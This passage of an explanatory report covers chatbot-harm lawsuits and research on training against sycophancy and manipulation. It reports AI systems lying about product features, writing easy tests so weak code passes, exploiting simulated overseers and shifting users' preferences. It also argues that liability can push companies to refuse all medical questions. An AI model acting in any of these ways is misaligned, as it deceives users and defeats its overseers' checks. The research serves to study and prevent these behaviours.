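A company can learn from a lawsuit about harm that its user ratings did not record. The injured person need not have rated anything, and may be a relative or a stranger who never used the product. Lawyers can obtain chat logs and internal documents, ask doctors for their opinions, and reconstruct months of events. For rare and severe injuries, the resulting account is far more detailed than a thumbs-down, although both sides select evidence to support their case.

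Feedback from lawsuits arrives late. Wan's parents sued more than eight months after OpenAI had retired the model she used, so any judgment will be about a model no longer available in ChatGPT. The lesson could still apply to later models if they give similar advice. Companies also make changes before a verdict. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents whose children might be in distress. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* notes that Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats before it settled. Regulators and newspapers were also pressing both companies, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

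Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* argues that the Raine case could change the industry because its precedents could affect all AI products. Such a change is more likely if the case reaches a judgment, because a confidential settlement compensates a family but leaves other companies knowing little about which design choice a court would have found unlawful.

Harm spread thinly across many people leads to almost no private suits. If a chatbot did $5 worth of harm to each of ten million people, the total would be $50 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer over $5. A class action can combine small claims, but judges may refuse to group people whose beliefs and circumstances differ. State suits can fill part of this gap. None of these suits works well for harm to an institution or to the quality of public debate, which may have no identifiable victim.

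Liability also does little to deter losses larger than a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $2 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. Compulsory insurance could narrow the difference if insurers could estimate the risk. Liability is therefore a poor safeguard against the catastrophes that some researchers fear, which might also disrupt the courts.

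Speech defences could block some claims altogether. In *Garcia*, the judge was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. FIRE, a free-speech group, objects in its case summary *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge analysed the issue only briefly, even though the same defence has defeated similar claims against other media for decades. A widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State shooting argues that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. FIRE has a point about the precedents, since courts have usually refused to hold publishers liable for what readers did with their ideas, but a chatbot differs from a book in that it can answer a particular person's questions for months.

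If courts keep allowing claims about design while excluding claims about expression, companies will have more reason to add age checks and parental controls than to make their systems' answers less flattering. A trained tendency to flatter is hard to classify as either design or expression, because it results from the developer's design choices but users encounter it only as words.

The legal rules may also discourage companies from studying harm. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. The judge let it proceed partly because Google's employees had allegedly researched the dangers of its models. But negligence law encourages companies to study harm, because they can be liable for risks they should have discovered. A company probably faces the least legal risk if it looks for problems and fixes them promptly,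 and the most if it finds them and does nothing.

Liability is likely to make companies overcautious when the people who benefit from a chatbot's advice never appear in court. Suppose that a chatbot's medical answers prevent 20 deaths a year and cause five. The company may have to pay for the five but gets little credit for the 20, so refusing all medical questions would reduce its legal costs but lead to 15 more deaths a year. Courts can limit this problem by comparing the chatbot with a reasonable alternative design and counting the benefits that the alternative would lose. Under strict liability for any wrong answer, they would have no reason to make that comparison.

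Companies may also concentrate on precautions that look good in court. OpenAI could cite more than 100 referrals to help because referrals are easy to find and count in a chat log. A developer that trained a chatbot to give more referrals would have better evidence for its defence, whether or not the referrals changed what users did.

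## Changing what training sees or what it rewards

A company can learn from a lawsuit that its chatbot did harm, but it cannot train the chatbot on a verdict, because training needs scores for many thousands of replies. Researchers have proposed two ways to change those scores. One is to track people for longer, so that what happens to them later counts towards the reward. The other is to stop rewarding a system for results it gets by changing what people believe or want. The two can conflict, because giving more weight to later outcomes lets a system gain more by changing the person who will judge them.

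### Rating an answer after seeing what followed

Hindsight simulation, a method that Liang and colleagues published in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, shows raters a plausible outcome before they judge. It works like this:

1. The chatbot answers a user's questions.
2. A real or simulated user decides what to do, such as buying a product.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" works out what follows, such as whether the product does what the buyer needed.
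4. A rater who has seen both the conversation and the outcome judges the chatbot.
5. Training uses these ratings in place of the immediate ones.

The method replaces the user's own forecast of how well things will go, which Liang and colleagues call foresight value, with the world model's forecast, called hindsight value.

In the sibling case, suppose a talk that goes well is worth 1, one that goes badly is worth −1, and dropping the matter is worth 0. If a flattering reply leaves the user thinking that the talk has a 70% chance of going well, its foresight value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the world model correctly puts the chance at 20%, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A doubtful reply that persuades the user to drop the matter scores 0 either way. Adding hindsight to the ratings therefore changes the favoured reply from the flattering one to the doubtful one. Harm and reward, the two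 quantities in the covariance condition, then move in opposite directions.

This works only if the chatbot's reply can change what the simulated user does but not what results from a given action. Suppose the chatbot falsely says that a television has an 8K screen. A world model given this conversation would probably simulate the buyer enjoying an 8K picture, and the lie would earn a good rating. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The world model may still make mistakes, but the chatbot can no longer earn better ratings by causing them. The remaining mistakes can still affect what the chatbot learns. If the world model wrongly assumed that family confrontations usually ease tension, training would favour recommending them.

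Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Only the chatbot could see a table of facts about each option. When training used immediate ratings, simulated users became more satisfied as training went on, while their purchases got worse. One chatbot learned to claim that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained with hindsight said that none of the options had it.

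Two hundred people then tried the shopping chatbots. Each person received a requirement, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
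| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

Shopping, however, is a favourable case, because whether a television has an 8K screen is a checkable fact, and the study's participants learned the answer minutes after deciding. They also chose from a short list of questions and received prewritten replies. There is no table of facts about the sibling, so a world model would have to predict months of events from only one person's account. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough for problems that unfold in several stages.

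The formula for the user's benefit also treats the user's preferences as fixed. Hindsight can correct a user's false belief about a product, but the theory does not cover a conversation that changes what the user wants.

### Asking later, or predicting the answer

A developer could instead ask real users what happened. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose asking users who consent follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate chatbots and later, if the questions prove valid, to train the chatbots. Researchers already have well-tested questionnaires about life satisfaction and could add questions about a particular decision.

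The people who answer a survey may be unrepresentative. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users regret taking a chatbot's advice, and that 5% of them respond, compared with 20% of the rest. The company gets 185 replies, and only five of them (under 3%) express regret, although 10% of the users feel it. Offering a reward for answering could narrow the gap, but the survey would still take months.

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used in place of a late one to avoid the wait. The most common method, the surrogate index, combines several early measurements. Analysts use old records to learn how these measurements relate to the late outcome. They then take the same measurements in a short experiment on the new product and use them to predict the late outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies this method to price discounts, predicting long-term retention and revenue from what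 customers consume and spend early on.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method:

- nothing else differs systematically between the people who get the new product and those who don't, which random assignment ensures;
- once we know the early measurements and the person's background, knowing which product the person had tells us nothing more about the late outcome;
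- the relationship between early and late outcomes is the same in the experiment as in the old records.

The second assumption is the doubtful one for chatbots. Suppose a company uses a user's calm the next day as a surrogate for not breaking with their family. In its old records, 2% of calm users and 6% of upset users broke with their families within four months. A flattering version of the chatbot raises the share of calm users from 50% to 80%, so the company predicts that the overall rate of breaks will fall from 4% to 2.8%. But suppose flattery also makes users more willing to start a confrontation, whether or not they feel calm. If the risk is now 5% for calm users and 9% for upset ones, the true rate rises to 5.8%.

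Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that even a strong correlation between surrogate and outcome does not prevent this. According to *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), three conditions together rule it out: people with better surrogates have better outcomes, the treatment never makes high surrogate values less common, and among people with the same surrogate value, those who got the treatment do better. The flattering chatbot fails only the third condition. To check that condition, the company has to wait for the late outcome in at least one experiment.

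The method can fail even when the whole long-term effect occurs through what the early measurements capture. If something unmeasured, such as loneliness, affects both how much people use a chatbot now and whether they keep using it, old records will be misleading about how increasing use would affect retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change could then raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention.

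Companies that run many experiments can also compare the average early result of each past experiment with its average late result. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) shows that this requires weaker assumptions than working from individual records. But it requires many completed experiments, including some with the kind of harm the company hopes to predict. Averages can also hide people for whom a better early result goes with a worse late one. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) mentions earlier work that puts limits on how many such people there could be.

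### A coaching app that counts the burden of its own messages

Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, describe a system designed with a delayed harm in mind. It will decide twice a day, six days a week, whether to send a heart patient a suggestion to be active. Its goal is to improve how patients feel about exercise, which a survey measures once a week. The designers drew two routes from a message to those feelings:

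message → activity and expected enjoyment → feelings next week

message → less use of the app → app seems less useful → feelings two weeks later

The second route represents the burden of getting too many messages or messages at bad times. A system that accounted only for the next few hours would miss this burden.

The team compared several versions in a simulation built from the records of 28 people in an earlier trial. Each version multiplied the value of a result by a fixed factor for every week of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a result three weeks away keeps 73% of its value, and with 0.5 it keeps about 13%. The version with a factor of 0.9 did better than the one with 0.5, but by itself it did no better than deciding each message by coin toss.

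Because 12 decisions share one weekly score, the system could not easily identify which messages had helped. The only version that beat the coin also used activity and app records to divide the weekly score among the 12 decisions. Its advantage was small unless messages had a strong immediate effect. The real trial, with about 75 patients using the system for 36 weeks, was due to start in autumn 2026 and has no results yet. The system has three advantages over a general chatbot: it makes one simple kind of decision, the patients agreed to a goal, and experts could list the likely side effects beforehand.

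### A longer horizon can reward changing the person

The main objection to rewarding a system for outcomes over a longer period is that people's preferences can change during that period. A system rewarded for a person's satisfaction over the next year can do what the person wants, or it can change the person's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. A longer period leaves more time for such a change to increase the reward.

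*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models how an AI system can change the person who scores its actions. At each step, the world is in some state s and the person is in some cognitive state θ, which includes any beliefs, wants and moods that affect their judgment. The system takes an action a, which can change both s and θ. The person's score for that step is R_θ(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next state of the world. Because the score depends on θ, the same person can score the same action differently after their beliefs, wants or moods change.

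In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially hates such material and scores it −100. Seeing it once makes him a believer, and he then scores it +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the total for showing it at every step depends on whether Bob's initial or later scores are used.

| Number of steps | Bob as he is at each step | Bob as he was at the start | Bob as he is at the end |
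|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |

If Bob scores each step as it happens, converting him loses 100 in the first step and makes up the loss in the second. From the third step on, converting him scores higher overall than leaving him alone. If Bob scores everything at the end, converting him scores higher even with a single step. A survey four months after a conversation is close to this last case, because the conversation has helped shape the person who fills it in.

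Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible cognitive states and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the system can get a higher average score from the changed person than it could ever get from the original one, then making the change always raises its total score over a long enough horizon. Even a small advantage is enough. For example, if changing someone loses the system 100 points but then gains it one extra point per step, its total is higher after more than 100 steps.

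Shortening the horizon does not reliably prevent these harms, though. Clickbait raises a person's engagement now and lowers their trust later, so a recommender that counts only the next click is rewarded for showing it, while one with a longer horizon is not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and lets slow influence raise the reward, but also counts later losses that a short horizon misses. Which effect is largest depends on the product.

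They then compare eight possible goals for a system whose users can change. Choosing among them again means deciding whose preferences count, but here a developer has to decide before training begins.

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Their preferences at the end | Ignores everything they objected to on the way |
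| Their preferences at the start | Holds people to views they might have outgrown |
| The preferences they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Their preferences at each moment, but without altering how those preferences develop | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |
| Their reaction to the next step only | Still rewards clickbait, and makes systems less capable |
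| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Every set of preferences the person might come to have, none of which may do worse than without the system | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

The third row can still lead to harm, although it looks safest because a system that serves a person's original wishes seems to have no reason to alter them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and finds that he hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to.

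Carroll and colleagues think that all eight goals either permit influence that people would object to or are too cautious to be useful. Their tiny examples prove that each goal can fail, but not that it usually will. They also assume that the designer knows exactly how people's preferences change and what would have happened without the system. Real designers know neither, which makes the problem worse. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that people without any theory of changing selves help their friends in ways that most of us find acceptable.

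Good and bad influence can have the same mathematical description. Every number in Bob's table could stay the same if the example involved piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories.

### Leaving the user's mind out of the score

Instead of deciding which changes of mind are good, a developer could give the system no credit for any of them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* applies this to any part of the world that is "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to damage by deliberate interference. A user's preferences are the standard example. A path-specific objective gives an action the score

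U(a, Z_ā),

where a is the action, U is the reward, and Z_ā is the state that the delicate part would have been in if the system had taken some default action instead.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* illustrates this with a robot fetching an ice cream. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. Ordinary training teaches the robot to push the person into the river and take the short way. A path-specific objective scores the short way as though the person were still standing there, which makes it worth nothing, so the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, because it can still respond to changes in the delicate state (here, the person's position) even though it gains nothing by causing them.

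The robot also gains nothing by preventing them. If knocking the person into the river made the long way slightly quicker, the robot would do it, because its score is calculated as if the person stays on the path. The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose it can give three replies, and changes in the user's mood affect how often the user returns.

| Reply | Value of the information | Gain or loss in use through mood | Ordinary score | Score with mood left out |
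|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Flattering | 4.0 | +3.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Accurate but crushing | 5.2 | −4.0 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

Ordinary training favours the flattering reply. Leaving the user's mood out of the score removes that incentive to flatter, but it also removes the only incentive to avoid demoralising the user, and the third reply then scores slightly higher than the others.

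For this reason, the method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. The paper suggests that political views may be fairly stable because people already meet influences from many directions. But it adds that if the posts that best fit a person's outlook would also radicalise that person, an accurate recommender will show those posts even if it has no incentive to radicalise anybody. In the paper's news simulation, even random recommendations shifted people's tastes a little.

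Designers also have to estimate Z_ā, the state of mind the user would otherwise have had. The paper suggests that they simulate the user under a default system they trust, assume some normal rate of change, or use the user's initial state. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot isolate the effect along one causal path, so each estimate rests on assumptions.

Excluding effects on users' beliefs and tastes from training is also harder for chatbots than for recommenders. A recommender can earn clicks without changing anyone's tastes, but advice does nearly all its good by changing what someone believes. If training ignored every change of belief, it would reward a correct explanation no more than an empty one. A developer would have to count some beliefs, such as when a train leaves, and ignore others, such as that a sibling is malicious, even though the same sentence can produce both.

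### Putting a price on changed preferences

A penalty leaves a system's influence on people in the reward calculation but lowers the reward when the system uses it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what people chose from the items they were offered. The model infers how people's preferences were changing and predicts how they would change under a new recommender before its release. A company could use these predictions to reject the recommender or to train another that avoids the changes.

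The researchers describe two courses that they consider fairly safe, instead of trying to define a bad change. In one, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would with random recommendations. Each item the user chooses then gets three scores, for how well it suits the user's current preferences and the preferences the user would have in each of the two safe cases. An item that appeals only to preferences the recommender has created scores well on the first and badly on the other two.

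They tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by the users' current preferences, −0.08 by their original ones, and −1.09 by those they would have developed with random recommendations. One trained on the sum of all three scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement, the first score, fell by about 30%, while the total rose from 6.33 to 16.05. We would expect the total to rise, since the second recommender was trained on it, so the drop in engagement is more informative.

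The penalty also worked when the recommender trained on the learned model of users, as a real company would not have the true model. The learned model overestimated the manipulative recommender's total as 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked the recommenders correctly. The researchers had designed the simulation so that manipulation would benefit the recommender, and real preferences are more complicated than a position on a circle.

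Unlike a path-specific objective, a penalty also gives a system a reason to avoid unintended changes. In the example above, it could count the crushing reply's effect on mood. But it would also discourage changes that do people good, unless they matched one of the courses the designers had listed. A reply that leads someone to see a sibling more fairly moves that person away from where they started, and so does one that turns them against the sibling.

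### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

Another way to stop a system from working on people over time is to train each step separately. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, combine this with an overseer who looks ahead. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) The reward for a step is

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later.

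Later outcomes do not count toward the reward. The system can still learn plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer when the system takes them.

In one test, a language model wrote checks for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training rewarded the whole sequence, so the model learned to write checks that were correct but very easy, and its poor code scored very well. With MONA, writing easy checks no longer earned the model a reward when its code later passed them. The model scored lower on its own checks, but its code did better on a separate set it had not written.

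A similar scheme for a chatbot might treat each conversation as a step. Training could then no longer reward a reply on Monday for making the user more dependent and so more likely to give high ratings on Friday, but it could still reward that reply for pleasing the user at the time. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy in individual replies, and that the system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about what a step will achieve.

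They also disagree with Liang and colleagues about hindsight. One of their experiments based the overseer's approval on a simulated outcome, with a frozen copy of a model playing the later steps. The system soon learned to exploit that copy, and the behaviour MONA was supposed to prevent came back. For future systems much more capable than people, they think it will be safer to keep outcomes out of the score and improve overseers' judgment by other means.

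This is a real conflict over future systems, but the two teams tested different things. Liang and colleagues studied lies that work within one conversation, which MONA does not address. Farquhar and colleagues studied multi-step plans, where each outcome that counts toward the reward gives the system something new to exploit. A developer might get some of both benefits by letting overseers study the results of past conversations while keeping the outcome of the current one out of its score. Outcomes would then slowly influence training again, because each new model would learn from overseers who had learned partly from the results of earlier models' conversations.

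An AI trained with MONA also misses good plans that people would not recognise as good. The paper's example is a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that baffled experts during a match in 2016 and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues recommend closer monitoring instead of MONA for present systems.

### A mode that people choose

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one widely available mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt into this mode and could choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The ordinary mode would remain for coding, summaries and other work that users can judge immediately.

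They give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a romantic interest is losing interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Given every few days for two months, it can keep the person from facing what is happening, although no single reply deserves a bad rating. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal that could help, from cheapest to most expensive:

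- scores for features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's point of view;
- a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out;
- comparisons between whole conversations according to how much regret or clarity people report later.

The signals that are easy to collect are surrogates for later outcomes and need to be checked against them, for the reasons given above. Those that are harder to collect depend on the judgment of a person whom the chatbot may have changed.

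Many people will object that this is paternalistic. A company would decide what a good life is and train a machine to nudge adults towards it, and an assistant that lectured people about their choices would be unpleasant and presumptuous. Anderson and colleagues rather invite this objection by comparing a good adviser to a parent who refuses a child sweets. They reply that people would opt in, that the chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement by reference to the user's own goals or the evidence, and that the user could overrule it or leave the mode at any time. They concede that this does not fully remove paternalism, because default settings, labels and wording also steer people, and they want outsiders to be able to check those too.

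The reply is partly convincing. Someone who asks for a coach on a calm day has agreed to be challenged before the chatbot could change their mind, which is better evidence of consent than approval afterwards. The person can also say what they want to achieve, which is a narrower target than well-being in general. But the people who most need a candid answer may not choose the mode, and those who do can switch it off just when it would help. A user also cannot opt in on behalf of a sibling. Anderson and colleagues therefore want limits on harm to others as well, which would have to apply whatever the user had chosen.

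They also recognize that following people's lives for months could become surveillance, so they would collect as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. They add that companies already shape users' lives by training for engagement and retention, without anyone checking the results.

So far, the laboratories have mostly reported better testing, such as OpenAI's long conversations with simulated users, which might catch the repeated reassurance in Anderson and colleagues' example. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction would extend the observation period, but it could still miss a case like Bob's, because he was satisfied at the end of his conversion.
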